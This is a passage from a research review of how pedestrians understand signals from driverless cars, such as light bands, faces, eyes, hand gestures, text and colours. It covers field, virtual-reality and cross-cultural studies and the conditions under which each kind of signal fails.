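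The size of the crowd may also have affected these times. Each display was on the road for about the same time, but nearly four times as many people encountered the face as encountered the car motif or the abstract strip. Pedestrians may walk more slowly in a crowd and look where others are looking.

The face and the car motif were both much clearer than the abstract strip. If the displays were equally clear, gaps this large would have probabilities of about 0.004 and 0.01 by Fisher's exact test. The face and the car motif differed little in clarity. The researchers write that the face had the highest ratings for clarity, confidence and trust, but in their own counts it led only on clarity, and by only one person. The car motif had more positive answers on confidence and trust, though the differences could easily be due to chance. *Ghost Busting*, an earlier report on the same survey by Large,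 Hallewell and colleagues, names the car motif as the clearest display. Average liking did not differ significantly among the three.

These results cannot show how much the face itself helped, because it came with a written message on a large panel low on the car, while the abstract strip had no words and sat in a narrow line above the windscreen. The car motif combined a similar strip with a picture and two words on the panel, but had no face. Adding the panel raised the number who found the message clear from at most 3 of 18 to 14 of 23. The words probably explain much of the improvement in both of the clearer displays. Showing the speech bubble with and without the face would test this.

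The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers approached people who had visibly reacted to the car, and those people chose whether to respond. The researchers also could not match anyone's answers to that person's behaviour on video.

### Most people decided without the display

The survey included 43 people who had been waiting to cross. Only 17 had noticed the display before they decided, and 10 said it had influenced them. All 10 had seen the face or the car motif. When the researchers asked what had mattered most, 25 of 62 answers named the car's speed, 18 its distance and 10 the display. Almost everyone in the video crossed in front of the car, whatever the display showed.

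When people were asked what a future driverless car "or its occupants" should communicate, nine of the 35 answers mentioned a gesture or hand signal, seven mentioned lights and only one mentioned text. The reference to occupants may have made people think of hands. Even so, hardly anyone asked for words, although words had probably made the Nottingham displays clear.

Sixty-three pedestrians, about 12% of those filmed, also gestured to the car, and 47 of the gestures appeared to be thanks. Only 9% of people gestured when the car showed the face, the same share as with no signal, compared with 18% for the car motif and 22% for the abstract strip. Large and colleagues nevertheless see the gestures as support for human-like displays. Some pedestrians may have been thanking a driver they assumed was there.

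### Lights that nobody had explained

The abstract strip's poor result is consistent with an earlier test of lights in Germany. For *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI*, Hensch, Neumann and colleagues (2019) put a cyan light bar on the roof of a van and drove it around a university car park in Chemnitz over three days in June 2018. A steady light meant the van was driving itself, a flashing light meant it was approaching, and a sweeping light meant the pedestrian could cross. Some people saw the van without a light. The driver was hidden on some runs and visible on others.

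The researchers interviewed 173 passers-by, whose average age was 29. Most (89%) had noticed the light, but 86% did not think it was meant for them. Of the 137 people whose guesses the team analysed, 52 had no idea what the light meant, 30 took it for a warning, 22 thought of the police and 11 of another emergency vehicle. Only 10 connected it with a driverless car. A warning is fairly close to the flashing light's intended meaning, but "the pedestrian can cross" was not among the common answers.

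Even after participants were told what the three lights meant, they rated them an average of only 3.2 out of 7 for comprehensibility, with no significant difference among the three. They were much more positive about the general idea of light signals on driverless cars, rating its usefulness 5.8 out of 7.

The cyan bar may have added to the confusion because it was on the roof, where police cars and ambulances carry blue lights. A band around the windscreen might avoid this. The finding about who the light was meant for also needs some caution, because 17% of participants said they had not interacted with the van at all. If the van was only passing by, they were right that the light was not for them.

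Still, 86% is very high, and it fits the doubts that participants in Beijing had about the light but rarely had about the gestures. Large and colleagues do not report asking people whom they thought the face was addressing, so their study cannot show whether gestures keep this advantage on a real road.

Hensch and colleagues also used video to measure how long pedestrians turned their heads towards the van. People looked longer when the light flashed or swept than when it was steady, and the steady light did no better than no light. This analysis covers 389 of the 1,526 people filmed. It leaves out people whose heads were not clearly visible on video and those who looked at the van the whole time or not at all, so it cannot show how many people a light attracts who would otherwise have ignored the van.

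### A light bar after a short explanation

People in Sweden understood a light bar far better after some training. For *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (2018), Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues mounted a one-metre strip of white and yellow lights above the windscreen of a Volvo. The middle of the strip lit up when the car was driving itself. The light spread outwards when the car was about to yield, pulsed slowly while the car waited and shrank back when the car was about to drive off.

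The researchers instead made the real driver look like a passenger. They used a right-hand-drive car, concealed its steering wheel and put a dummy wheel on the left. The person at the dummy wheel read a newspaper whenever the car was supposedly driving itself.

In the first experiment, nine people stood beside a quiet street at a university in Gothenburg and imagined that they were at a zebra crossing. Eight noticed the lights but could not tell what they were for. After the researchers explained the signals and demonstrated them once, all nine correctly read the signals for yielding, waiting and driving off, and seven correctly read the one for automated driving. Three said they would cross before the car had stopped if it showed the lights, and one said so if it did not.

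In the second experiment, 24 people walked across the roadway in a parking garage to a payment machine and back. Beforehand, they had practised with the car and heard an explanation of the lights. They rated how safe they felt on a scale from one to five.

| Approaching car | Median feeling of safety |
|---|---|
| Driver who sought eye contact | 5 |
| Supposedly self-driving, with lights | 5 |
| Supposedly self-driving, without lights | 3 |

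This experiment is one of the few to compare a light signal with a human signal on a real car, and the two did equally well. One participant described the lights as "almost like having eye contact with the driver". But both signals received the top rating on a five-point scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. The experiment also measured how safe participants felt, rather than how well they understood the signals.

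The newspaper may have made the lights seem more useful than they would be on an empty car. A person behind the wheel who ignores the road is alarming, and several participants said they had looked to the driver for information. Pedestrians might feel less uneasy about an empty car, which would leave less unease for the lights to reduce.

### A light band at a real crossing

In *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), a team at the Technical University of Munich hid the purpose of the experiment from 30 volunteers so that they would behave naturally. The volunteers, mostly students and all aged 30 or under, believed they were helping to test the accuracy of GPS tracking. They walked a fixed route on university grounds open to other traffic. A BMW with a hidden driver met each of them 12 times and always stopped. It showed each of three cyan signals three times and no signal three times, in random order.

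| Signal | Intended message | Average time before crossing |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | 2.30 seconds |
| Short lit section that followed the pedestrian | "I saw you" | 1.71 seconds |
| Slowly pulsing band and a lamp aimed at the pedestrian | "I saw you" and "I'm letting you go ahead" | 1.54 seconds |
| Slowly pulsing band | "I'm letting you go ahead" | 1.41 seconds |

The times start when the car began to brake and the signal came on. People set off significantly sooner with the pulsing band, alone or with the lamp, than with no signal. Their times with the lit section that followed them did not differ significantly from those with no signal or with the other signals. This section is the closest that a plain light comes to a gaze, because it picks out one person and shows them that the car has detected them. The result is a reason to doubt that showing people they have been noticed,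 with a light or with eyes, is enough to make them set off sooner.

The pulsing band's gain of 0.89 seconds is close to the gain of about a second that Lau and colleagues measured with a similar band on a test track. But the Munich volunteers had received no explanation, and passers-by in Chemnitz could not make sense of the lights they saw. One likely reason for the difference is that the volunteers met the same car repeatedly and it stopped every time. They may also have reacted to the sudden appearance of a light without knowing what it meant. The researchers explained all three signals before asking which was easiest to understand, so the answers do not show whether the volunteers had understood the light before then.

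The pulsing band may instead have reassured people that a stopped car would stay put, without helping them predict that a moving one would yield. According to the published figures, the car was travelling at 20 km/h when it began to brake seven metres from the participant, and it stopped four metres away. Stopping steadily over those three metres would take about 1.1 seconds, so the average volunteer would have set off after the car had stopped, even with the band. The figures may be wrong, however, since they imply a deceleration of 5.1 m/s², which is very hard braking for a car slowing mainly through its electric motor, as this one did.

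The sample was also smaller than it seems. The team lost the data from one of its two crossing points and excluded one volunteer who paid no attention to traffic. Judging by the test statistics, 23 people had complete data.

In the interviews, 13 people chose the pulsing band as the easiest signal to understand and 13 chose the section that followed them. Only 13 had noticed the lamp, and three people mistook it for a camera. Sixteen participants mentioned using the car's braking to judge what it would do, and 11 mentioned using the signals.

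*Go Ahead, Please!* describes two earlier studies of the same signals on real cars, with less encouraging results. Crossing times did not differ significantly among the signals in a Munich test-track study, and the signals may not have affected crossing decisions in another study in Turin. So a pulsing band can help people cross sooner in front of a real car, but not reliably.

### Cars with moving eyes

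For *A Field Study on Pedestrians' Thoughts toward a Car with Gazing Eyes* (2023), Gui, Toda and colleagues in Japan mounted a pair of mechanical eyes on a real car and drove it in a public open space. They moved the eyes to interact with pedestrians, who had received no explanation, and then gave the pedestrians a questionnaire. They aimed to collect people's thoughts and develop hypotheses, so the study does not provide an error rate or a comparison with a light.

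The better-known evidence that such eyes help people cross safely comes from a virtual-reality experiment. The University of Tokyo's *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (2022) reports that participants made safer or more efficient choices when a vehicle's robotic eyes either looked at them or looked away. The team built a real cart with the eyes, but participants did not have to cross a real road in front of it.

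Jaguar Land Rover also tested eyes on driverless pods in 2018. According to the technology site New Atlas, pedestrians felt safer crossing in front of the pods when the eyes turned toward them. Feeling safer, like preferring a virtual driver who looked at people, is not evidence that pedestrians understood the signal.

The only gestures these studies tested were therefore faces and eyes. None tested a waving hand or a nod, even though both did well against other signals in some laboratory experiments.

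### What driverless cars in service show

Tran and colleagues compared the research with what companies had put on the road, using company websites and media reports up to 2025. They list ten passenger-car deployments, several of which have little or no added signalling for pedestrians.

| Company | Signals on the outside of the car |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Roof display with rider identifiers and coloured icons; messages to cyclists about opening doors; sounds |
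| Zoox | Coloured lights and ordinary turn signals |
| Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai | Mainly the car's motion, with no widely used added signal that the companies have documented |
| WeRide | Ordinary horn |
| Navya and Drive.ai | Experiments with text, symbols and emoji |

Waymo has the most developed signalling system, but much of it is not about crossing the road. The dome on the roof houses lidar, a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser pulses (Theresa, 2026, *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?*). In 2020, Waymo used lights on the dome to help riders find their car. By 2023, it had added yellow and green icons that warned of people crossing the road or getting in and out. A warning that somebody is crossing seems more useful to other drivers than to the person crossing.

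Tran and colleagues describe no hand, nod or moving eyes on any of these passenger cars. The emoji that Navya and Drive.ai tried come closest to a gesture signal. Small delivery robots are more expressive, and those from Kiwibot and Serve Robotics use features such as eyes or emoji. They travel slowly among people on pavements, where a misunderstanding is less likely to injure anyone.

Companies considered gestures. Habibovic and colleagues note that Google's early patent on notifying pedestrians included a robotic hand. Tran and colleagues found animated eyes and a smiling front among 29 concept designs for passenger cars, but such features had largely disappeared by the time companies put cars into service.

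### Lamp rules and turquoise lights

Rules for vehicle lamps limit the use of new signals. In the United States and Canada, safety standards restrict the colour, position, brightness and flashing of a car's exterior lamps. A United Nations regulation allows cars to project only white symbols onto the road, but does not specify their shape. Regulators wrote these rules for vehicles in general, and Tran and colleagues found few rules specifically about how driverless cars communicate.

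The few rules and standards for these signals mainly concern showing that a car is driving itself. Singapore's 2024 rules for driverless vehicle trials provide for a distinctive light to show this. China published a draft standard for such lamps in 2023, and the engineering organisation SAE International has issued recommendations for them. Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise lights for the same purpose.

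A turquoise light that signals automated driving does not show whether the car will yield, so pedestrians still have to judge that from the car's motion. Pedestrians have also found the light's message hard to read. In Gothenburg, the signal for automated driving was the only one that anybody still misread after training. In Chemnitz, the steady light with that meaning attracted no more attention than no light.

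Evidence about how well pedestrians understand signals does not explain why companies prefer lights to gestures. Lights are more common than words on cars in service, although untrained people understand words better. Rules on vehicle lamps explain only part of the choice, since a hand made of lights would presumably have to meet the same limits on colour and flashing as a light band. Official advice is a more direct argument against a beckoning hand. The UK Highway Code, for example, tells drivers not to wave pedestrians across.

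Tran and colleagues think practical concerns first limit companies' choice of signal, because companies favour simple, robust devices that can withstand daily use and public scrutiny. Regulation then limits the choice further. This explanation fits the cars on the road better than the idea that companies tested both kinds of signal and found lights clearer. It remains an inference because the researchers relied on public documents and did not interview the companies.

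## Differences between countries in reading gestures, colours and text

A carmaker that sells the same driverless car in several countries needs signals that work in all of them. Designers often assume that lights work across countries better than gestures do, because a nod or a hand sign can mean different things in different places, whereas a light band has no fixed meaning anywhere. This assumption is hard to test because a signal can fail abroad for unrelated reasons. People may read it differently, they may not expect cars to stop for them whatever the signal, or they may understand it but dislike it. Research is also scarce. Tran and colleagues found only ten papers that focus on culture, with no more than three from any one year.

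### Nods, head shakes and hand signs

Psychologists use the word "emblem" for a gesture that a word or two could replace, such as a nod for "yes". People learn emblems much as they learn words, so the same movement can have different meanings in different countries. Pushing an open palm with spread fingers towards someone is an insult in Greece, but elsewhere the gesture means "stop". A raised thumb is traditionally rude in Iran. In much of East Asia, people beckon with the palm facing down, which Europeans can mistake for "go away".

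In Bulgaria, people traditionally nod to say no and shake their heads to say yes. Suppose a car there had the animated head from the Swedish experiment, which nods when the car is going to stop and shakes when it is not. A pedestrian who read the nod as "no" would wait on the pavement while the car stood in the road. This would delay both by a few seconds, and the pedestrian would probably realise from the stationary car that it was safe to cross.

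The opposite mistake is dangerous. If the car shook its head to warn that it was driving on, the same pedestrian could take this as "yes" and step out. Crossing a three-metre lane takes more than two seconds, and a car at 30 km/h covers nearly 20 metres in that time. The car might brake in an emergency, but its signal would still have put the pedestrian at risk.

An average error rate could easily hide this problem. In Sweden, participants chose to cross after only 0.3% of head shakes. If one pedestrian in 50 reversed the meaning and the rest did as well as the Swedish sample, accuracy would fall only from 99.7% to about 98%, even though that one person would walk in front of the car after almost every head shake.

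A manufacturer could swap the nod and the head shake on cars in Bulgaria, but this would only shift the danger to visitors. The car would nod when it was not going to stop, and a tourist would take the nod as permission to cross. A safer option would be to nod for yielding and never shake the head. People who misread the nod would only lose time, though the car would have no gesture for "I am not stopping".

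Nobody has tested how Bulgarians would read a nod shown on a car. The Bulgarian "no" often starts with an upward movement, while the animated head dipped first, so the two movements may not look alike. Many Bulgarians also know the foreign convention and might wonder which convention a foreign car was using.

### How the Beijing team screened its gestures

Chang and colleagues tried to avoid such problems when their panel screened the gesture library. They excluded the "OK" sign, based on a 2016 publication by Färber on communication in traffic, and a clasped-hands sign, which they considered too Chinese.

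Removing an insult protects people abroad, but removing the clasped hands, a local sign, may make the signals less clear in China. Chinese pedestrians might have understood that sign very well, and a car sold only in China could use it. Because the panel removed it, the experiment cannot show whether local people understand a strongly local gesture better than an international one.

The screening also does not show that the remaining gestures would work abroad. Every participant in the experiment lived in northern China, and the team took its traffic-control signals and sign language mainly from Chinese sources. Even in China, understanding the officer's palm seems to depend on training. One participant said they recognised it as a traffic police signal because they had a driving licence. Pedestrians who have never learned to drive may not know the signal, and foreign drivers may have learned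 a different one. The T-sign could be understood in more countries because it comes from sport, but mainly by people who follow the sports that use it.

A simple test abroad would be to show people each gesture on a car and ask what they think it means before offering any answers. Respondents to the Beijing survey instead chose which gesture best suited a given message, so the survey could not reveal a foreign meaning the researchers had not thought of.

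### Whether people expect a car to stop

A pedestrian who rarely sees drivers give way may doubt a yielding signal even if its meaning is clear. Wesseling's (2025) Delft dissertation, *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, describes Chinese traffic as fluid, with road users negotiating for space and honking just to show that they are there. In Germany, road users follow the rules more strictly and keep the horn for urgent warnings. Earlier research found that very few Chinese drivers stopped for pedestrians.

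A headset experiment published in 2019 tested the same signals in Mountain View in California, Mannheim in Germany and Shanghai. The 82 participants, aged 20 to 65, stood beside a virtual road and pressed a button when they thought they knew what an approaching car would do. The simulation then froze, and they said whether the car was going to give way or pass. This tests understanding better than the Beijing procedure, in which people answered after crossing.

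The car had a light band, a display behind the windscreen or no signal. The band pulsed slowly for "I will give way" and rapidly for "I will pass". The display showed a car behind a stop line for giving way and an open hand for passing. Both signals were white, so participants could not infer the meaning from colour. The signal appeared when the car was 40 metres away, and a yielding car began to brake at 20 metres. The car approached at 40 km/h, so for about 1.8 seconds only the signal indicated that it would stop.

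| Car's intention | Country | Correct with no signal | Correct with light band | Correct with icon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | United States | 59% | 87% | No significant change |
| Give way | Germany | 64% | 86% | No significant change |
| Give way | China | – | No significant change | No significant change |
| Pass | United States | 93% | No significant change | 69% |
| Pass | Germany | 97% | 83% | No significant change |
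| Pass | China | 95% | 82% | 80% |

The researchers designed both signals in Germany and expected the light band to give the most stable results across countries, because it resembles turn signals. The light band clearly helped Americans and Germans recognise a yielding car, but it did not significantly help the Chinese participants. With either signal, the Chinese participants answered sooner than without one, but not more accurately.

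The Chinese result is less clear than it looks, for two reasons. Judging from the test statistics, only about 22 people in Shanghai had complete data, against about 30 in each of the other two countries, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The result is also an average across three settings. Without a signal, Chinese participants recognised a yielding car best at a zebra crossing and worst in a car park, where nobody had a clear right of way. With either signal, their accuracy varied much less between settings. The signals may therefore have helped in the car park, where people had least reason to expect the car to stop.

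When the car was not going to stop, adding a signal made people less accurate in all three countries, although no single comparison in China was significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper gives the Chinese figure for no signal as both 95% and 97%, but only 95% matches a whole number of correct answers (42 out of 44, from 22 people with two encounters each). Some of the extra mistakes may have come from haste, since Americans answered sooner when a passing car had a signal and so had seen less of its motion.

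This is one of the few experiments to compare a hand sign, in this case an open hand, with an abstract light in several countries. Americans misread the hand icon in about 18 of 58 encounters, compared with four when there was no signal, even though their pedestrian signals use an orange raised hand for "don't walk". Because the icon was not orange, they may have thought it meant the car would wait. In Germany, only the light band significantly increased mistakes. In China, pedestrians made about nine mistakes with the hand and eight with the light, in 44 encounters each. These results do not suggest that lights are reliably safer than hand signs across countries.

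The researchers recommended showing a signal only when a car is already doing something safe, such as stopping, and adapting the signal before using it in another country. Their own comparison shows how hard it is to match conditions across countries. They placed a traffic guard at the zebra crossing, ready to stop the car, only in the American version and not in the other two countries.

Wesseling found another difference that may reflect expectations. In one headset experiment, participants also played a driver without the right of way, waiting at a junction while a driverless car approached, about to turn. Chinese participants waited an average of 10.0 seconds before driving on, and Germans 6.7 seconds. People who are used to negotiating for space may want to see a car turn before they believe its signal. But Wesseling also mentions patience and attitudes to risk as possible reasons, and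 we can't distinguish between these explanations from the waiting times alone.

### Light bands in other countries

Light bands have produced more consistent results elsewhere. *Highly Automated Vehicles’ Implicitly and Explicitly Communicated Intents to Interact with Pedestrians*, by Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues, reports an online experiment that repeated earlier German, Japanese and Singaporean studies with Dutch and British participants. In all five samples, a light band that showed the car's intention made people feel safer and more willing to cross than a static band or no band did. They also found it more trustworthy and supportive than the static band.

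In every country, when the light contradicted the car's motion, participants relied on the light so much that they might have put themselves at risk. Oehl and colleagues found only slight differences between countries in how far people did this. A light that works well in different countries can therefore also lead to overtrust in each of them. The results show whether participants were willing to cross, but not whether they interpreted the light correctly.

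A small online study with 28 people from the United States and Germany found that the benefits of LED strips were consistent in both countries. The American participants tended to take more risks when crossing. A signal that changes everyone's willingness to cross by the same amount could still lead to more unsafe crossings in a country where people were already less cautious.

Singer, Kobbert and colleagues (2022), in *Displaying the Driving State of Automated Vehicles to Other Road Users*, present their international virtual reality study as a first step towards harmonised regulation of new signalling devices. Wesseling, however, cites a 2020 comparison of Germany and China by Lanzer and colleagues to support the view that an interface that works in one culture may not work in another.

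### Smiles and lights in China and Germany

Wesseling's dissertation provides the most direct comparison of a human-like signal with lights in more than one country. In one of its studies, 30 people in China and 29 in Germany wore headsets and crossed in front of a virtual car, in surroundings adapted to their own country. The car always yielded. Its bumper showed a face that began to smile, a walking man like the one on pedestrian lights, a strip of coloured or white light, or nothing. Some cars used sounds instead. After each crossing, participants rated from one to seven how far they agreed that the car communicated intuitively.

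| Signal on the yielding car | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Walking man | 6.13 | 6.11 |
| Smiling face | 6.20 | 5.37 |
| Coloured light strip | 5.90 | 4.93 |
| White light strip | 5.07 | 2.19 |
| No signal | 4.97 | 1.85 |

The Chinese participants gave higher ratings to almost everything, including a car that showed no signal at all. Wesseling suggests that they may have been more positive about driverless cars or more reluctant to criticise. These scores therefore don't show that a smile is clearer in China than in Germany. Comparing signals within each country avoids most of this problem.

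In both countries, the smile scored much higher than the white light and slightly higher than the coloured one, though the slight lead could easily be due to chance. The lead over the white light is more convincing, but the face also changed colour as it smiled, so colour may explain part of it. In Germany, the walking man scored significantly higher than every other signal when Wesseling combined these ratings with those from the driver's role. In China, participants made few clear distinctions between the signals.

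Wesseling tested new designs with 35 people in China and 42 in Germany, this time using the same set of colours for all the signals. As pedestrians, participants again rated the walking man highest. They rated an animated pair of eyes with a smiling mouth second, with no significant difference from the walking man, and found it more intuitive than no signal. A simple moving light strip was no better than no signal. These results combine the two countries, and 88% of the German participants were men.

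A smile may have an advantage over nods and hand signs, whose meanings people have to learn, because people everywhere recognise joy fairly well. However, research that Wesseling cites suggests that people read expressions more accurately on faces from their own culture. Both headset experiments measured opinions about yielding cars only, so they cannot show how many people would have misread either signal.

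In Wesseling's survey of 251 people in China, 239 in Germany and 220 in the United States, respondents rated an exaggerated tilt of the car's body as less usable than an LED bar. They watched videos of seven ways for a car to communicate and rated each one after reading an explanation of it. The tilt averaged 3.69 out of 7 for usability, the LED bar 4.12 and a display with moving icons 5.37. Because respondents already knew what each signal meant, the scores show how much they liked the idea of each one, not whether they would have understood it.

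About 61% of survey respondents preferred that a car describe its own behaviour rather than advise other road users, with no significant difference between the three countries. The dissertation's summary calls this a preference for messages from the pedestrian's point of view, but the option people chose used messages from the car's point of view, such as "I brake, I see you". If the preference is real, it is slight evidence against using a beckoning hand in any of the three countries, since beckoning is a form of advice.

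*Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* describes a 2021 intercultural experiment in which Joisten and colleagues tested a smiling face and a walking man in virtual reality, with a group of other pedestrians present. This came close to comparing gestures with lights, but the walking man is a symbol, so it was another comparison without an abstract light.

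No published experiment appears to have compared a wave or a nod with an abstract light in more than one country and counted people's mistakes. The common claim that lights work better across countries than gestures is therefore an inference from the fact that emblems vary between countries. That variation is a good reason to be careful with head shakes and hand signs, but a much weaker argument against smiles, which did at least as well as lights in China and Germany. The claim also assumes that a signal with no prior meaning will not mislead people, but the rapidly pulsing band misled people in Mannheim even though it had no local meaning.

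### Red and green on a car

The meanings of colours in traffic seem to override most of their cultural meanings. Brides traditionally wear red in China and white in Europe, for example. But most of the participants Chang and colleagues interviewed in Beijing had guessed that red and green on the car meant the same as on traffic lights. People well beyond China share this understanding, because traffic lights almost everywhere use red for "stop" and green for "go".

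Participants in Beijing said they could not be sure of their guess until they tried crossing, and one insisted that neither colour on a car could show what it intended to do. Cautious participants found red easier. One said that a red light would definitely stop them, but that they might not dare to walk on green. A cautious person who misunderstands red therefore stays safe, but may not benefit from green.

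As in the online surveys, much of the remaining confusion is about whether the colour refers to the pedestrian's movement or the car's. This confusion comes from putting traffic-light colours on a vehicle, so it could arise in any country where drivers and pedestrians know those colours.

White and cyan avoid the conflict but help pedestrians less. Compared with no signal, Wesseling's white strip scored 0.1 points higher in China and 0.3 higher in Germany, while the coloured strip scored 0.9 and 3.1 points higher. This suggests that people in both countries used the colour to work out the message, at least on a car that was stopping. The scores provide no evidence about red on a car that keeps driving. Lamp laws also restrict which colours carmakers can use.

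### Words and symbols

Text does very well in most surveys, but these surveys are biased towards it because anyone who can complete a written questionnaire can read, and the researchers normally write the signal in a language that respondents know. Wesseling left text out of the headset experiments because of language barriers, dyslexia and differences in literacy. These studies therefore do not show how much the advantage of text would shrink for tourists, recent immigrants or people who cannot read.

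Some people can understand a short foreign word. The word that did best in the German headset experiment of 2019 was the English "WALK", but most participants were of an age at which many Germans know basic English. An older person in a country where few people speak English might not understand it, just as most European visitors would not understand Chinese characters.

Pedestrians can understand a symbol without sharing a language, but they still need to know the convention behind it. The walking man worked well in China and Germany, where pedestrian lights already show a green walking man. In the United States, the figure is usually white. American pedestrians would probably recognise a green one, but Wesseling's headset experiments included no Americans.

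Wesseling proposes building the same hardware into every car and changing the content with software. Different hardware for each country would cost more and cause problems when cars cross borders. Software could switch a display from German to French at the border, or replace one symbol with another. This would help local people more than visitors, because a French tourist in Germany would still see German text.

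A word that pedestrians can't read is less dangerous than a gesture that means the opposite in their country, because they can still judge by the car's motion. Short instructions are riskier, because a visitor who knows only a few words of the language might recognise "walk" in "don't walk" and miss the "don't".

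## Conditions under which each kind of signal fails

Even when a pedestrian knows what a nod or a pulsing light band means, the signal can fail because the pedestrian is too far away to make it out, the signal is meant for someone else, or the car does something different from what it indicates. Distance mainly weakens gestures. Crowds and false signals are a problem for both gestures and lights, although researchers have tested false signals almost entirely with lights, words and symbols.

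### Distance

From 40 metres, a pedestrian with good eyesight would see a life-size hand on the car but would struggle to tell apart two hand shapes that differ only in finger position. At that distance, a hand 20 cm long spans about 17 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), and a finger 2 cm wide spans 1.7. A person with normal sight can just separate details one minute apart.

This distance matters because a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop. A signal is most useful before the braking becomes obvious, so people on such a street need to read it from 30 or 40 metres away. At 30 km/h, the same braking takes less than 12 metres, and at that distance the finger is easy to see, spanning nearly six minutes of arc. Small gestures are therefore hard to see mainly on faster streets.

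A nod is harder to see than a hand. The animated head in *Ghost on the Windshield* dipped by four degrees. On a life-size head, that would move the nose by less than a centimetre, or about 0.7 minutes of arc from 40 metres. Pedestrians would probably miss such a small movement behind the reflective windscreen of a moving car. Designers could make the gestures bigger. A hand three times life size would fit on the front of most cars, and each finger would span about five minutes of arc at that distance.

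People can see a lamp that is too small to have a visible shape, as long as it is bright enough to stand out, but they need time to recognise its pattern. A band that pulses at 0.4 Hz, a rate used in several European prototypes, takes 1.25 seconds to go from bright to dim, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 17 metres. The double nod took only slightly less time.

Lights can also be hard to notice. In the Leeds learning experiment, people could see the cyan band only from about 28 metres, less than the stopping distance in the example. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) used a thicker, brighter band in the same kind of simulator because some people in pilot tests had overlooked the original.

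In *Pedestrians’ perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs*, Horn, Madigan and colleagues (2023) tested lights on a real self-driving car at a track in Italy. They recruited 24 employees of a car research centre, aged 24 to 62, and had usable data from about 20 in each test. The car approached at about 13 km/h with a cyan band under the windscreen. Either the whole band pulsed slowly to signal that the car was giving way, or a 35 cm lit section followed the pedestrian. Participants looked away until the car was about 10, 15 or 20 metres from them, then turned towards it and raised an arm as soon as they saw the light.

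When participants turned to look with the car 15 or 20 metres away, they spotted the short section from significantly farther away than the full band. Horn and colleagues had expected the larger light to do better, and suggest that the short section's movement and its contrast with the dark strip around it made it easier to see. The full band's slow pulse may also have made it less noticeable, because the light dimmed to 2% of its peak brightness in each cycle. Nobody looked until the car was close, so the experiment measured how soon people noticed a nearby light and did not test whether they would have seen one at 40 metres.

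Neither light changed how soon participants noticed the braking or felt safe to cross. At 20 metres, most were willing to cross before the slow car had begun to brake, so a light could add little. Nobody had explained the lights to participants, and they did not understand them just by seeing them. When participants were asked what the full band meant, 13 of their 29 answers were that the car had detected them, five were that it was braking and only four were that it was safe to cross.

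### Signals that change as the car approaches

A car could show a simple signal from far away and add detail once people can see it. *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2020) describes a test of this idea with 24 university students and staff, who watched videos of a real car and moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross. The yielding car braked from 50 km/h and stopped five metres away. A light bar on its bumper began pulsing at 60 metres. In one version, a patch of light also appeared on the windscreen at 25 metres, on the side where the pedestrian stood. In another, light gradually filled the windscreen to show how soon the car would stop. The researchers chose 25 metres because earlier work found that people look at the bumper of a distant car and at the windscreen of a close one.

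The patch worked best. Between 5.5 and 1.5 seconds before the car stopped, participants were significantly more willing to cross with it than with the bumper light alone. The progress bar added little until the last second, though about half of the participants preferred it.

The patch cannot explain all of its lead. If the car braked steadily, it was 25 metres away about 4.1 seconds before it stopped, so for more than a second participants had seen only the bumper light, which was identical in both versions. They saw each design in a separate block, after an explanation, so they may have been more willing to cross because they knew a confirmation was coming.

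The same idea could solve the distance problem for gestures if the car showed a light at long range and a face or hand close up. The experiment did not test this, although one participant compared the moving patch to a person turning to look at them.

### Angle, glare, darkness and impaired sight

There is little evidence on viewing conditions. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* mentions two studies with physical prototypes, one on a test track and one on public roads, in which the sun and the viewing angle affected how well people could see light signals. It also describes a computer simulation in which a display on the front of a car worked best only if that car was first in its lane. Wheelchair users in a design workshop said that roadside objects and standing pedestrians can block their view.

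Based on geometry, viewing angle probably affects drawn gestures more than lights. From 60 degrees to one side, a flat panel looks half as wide, so the fingers of a drawn hand begin to merge. A light band also looks shorter, but its colour and rhythm stay the same, and it can continue around the sides of the car, unlike a light that appears only on the windscreen.

Sunlight can wash out any signal made of lamps, including a hand drawn in lights. The band on the Italian car had a peak brightness of about 1,500 candelas per square metre, whereas a white surface in full sun reaches roughly 25,000. Horn and colleagues reduced reflections and increased contrast by putting a dark cover on the bonnet, but a car in service would not have that cover. The videos in the distance experiment were filmed on an overcast day. A mechanical hand should be easier to see in sunlight than lamps are, because the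 sun illuminates it.

At night, the order probably reverses, and light signals become easier to understand than gestures. Lamps stand out more in the dark, while a mechanical arm or a dipping bonnet can't be seen unless something lights it, though headlights may dazzle people trying to read a display on the grille. These points are inferred, since the Italian and Nottingham teams worked only in daylight.

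Poor eyesight shortens the distance at which people can read a gesture. Someone with half the normal sharpness of sight would be unable to make out the 2 cm finger beyond about 34 metres, and someone with a quarter of it beyond about 17. About one man in 12 of European descent has trouble telling red lights from green. Changing the light's rhythm or position as well would help those men, and their colour blindness would not affect how they read a gesture. All the participants in Horn and colleagues' study and in the distance experiment had normal or corrected sight, so the results probably overstate how well pedestrians in general would read the signals. Neither kind of signal helps a blind pedestrian. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with visual impairments preferred clear spoken messages.

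### Several pedestrians

A gesture can single out one person only if others can see that it is not for them. From a car 20 metres away, the directions to two people standing a metre apart differ by less than three degrees. The head in the Swedish experiment looked eight degrees to one side, which would be nearly three metres off target at 20 metres, and people still acted on its nod. Some bystanders may not notice the direction, and others may assume that a car stopping for their neighbour will stop for them too.

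A light band does not point in any direction. Wilbrink and Oehl explain in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (2026) that it signals the car's intention to everyone without showing where the car will stop. A pedestrian can therefore understand that the car is yielding but be wrong about whom it is yielding to.

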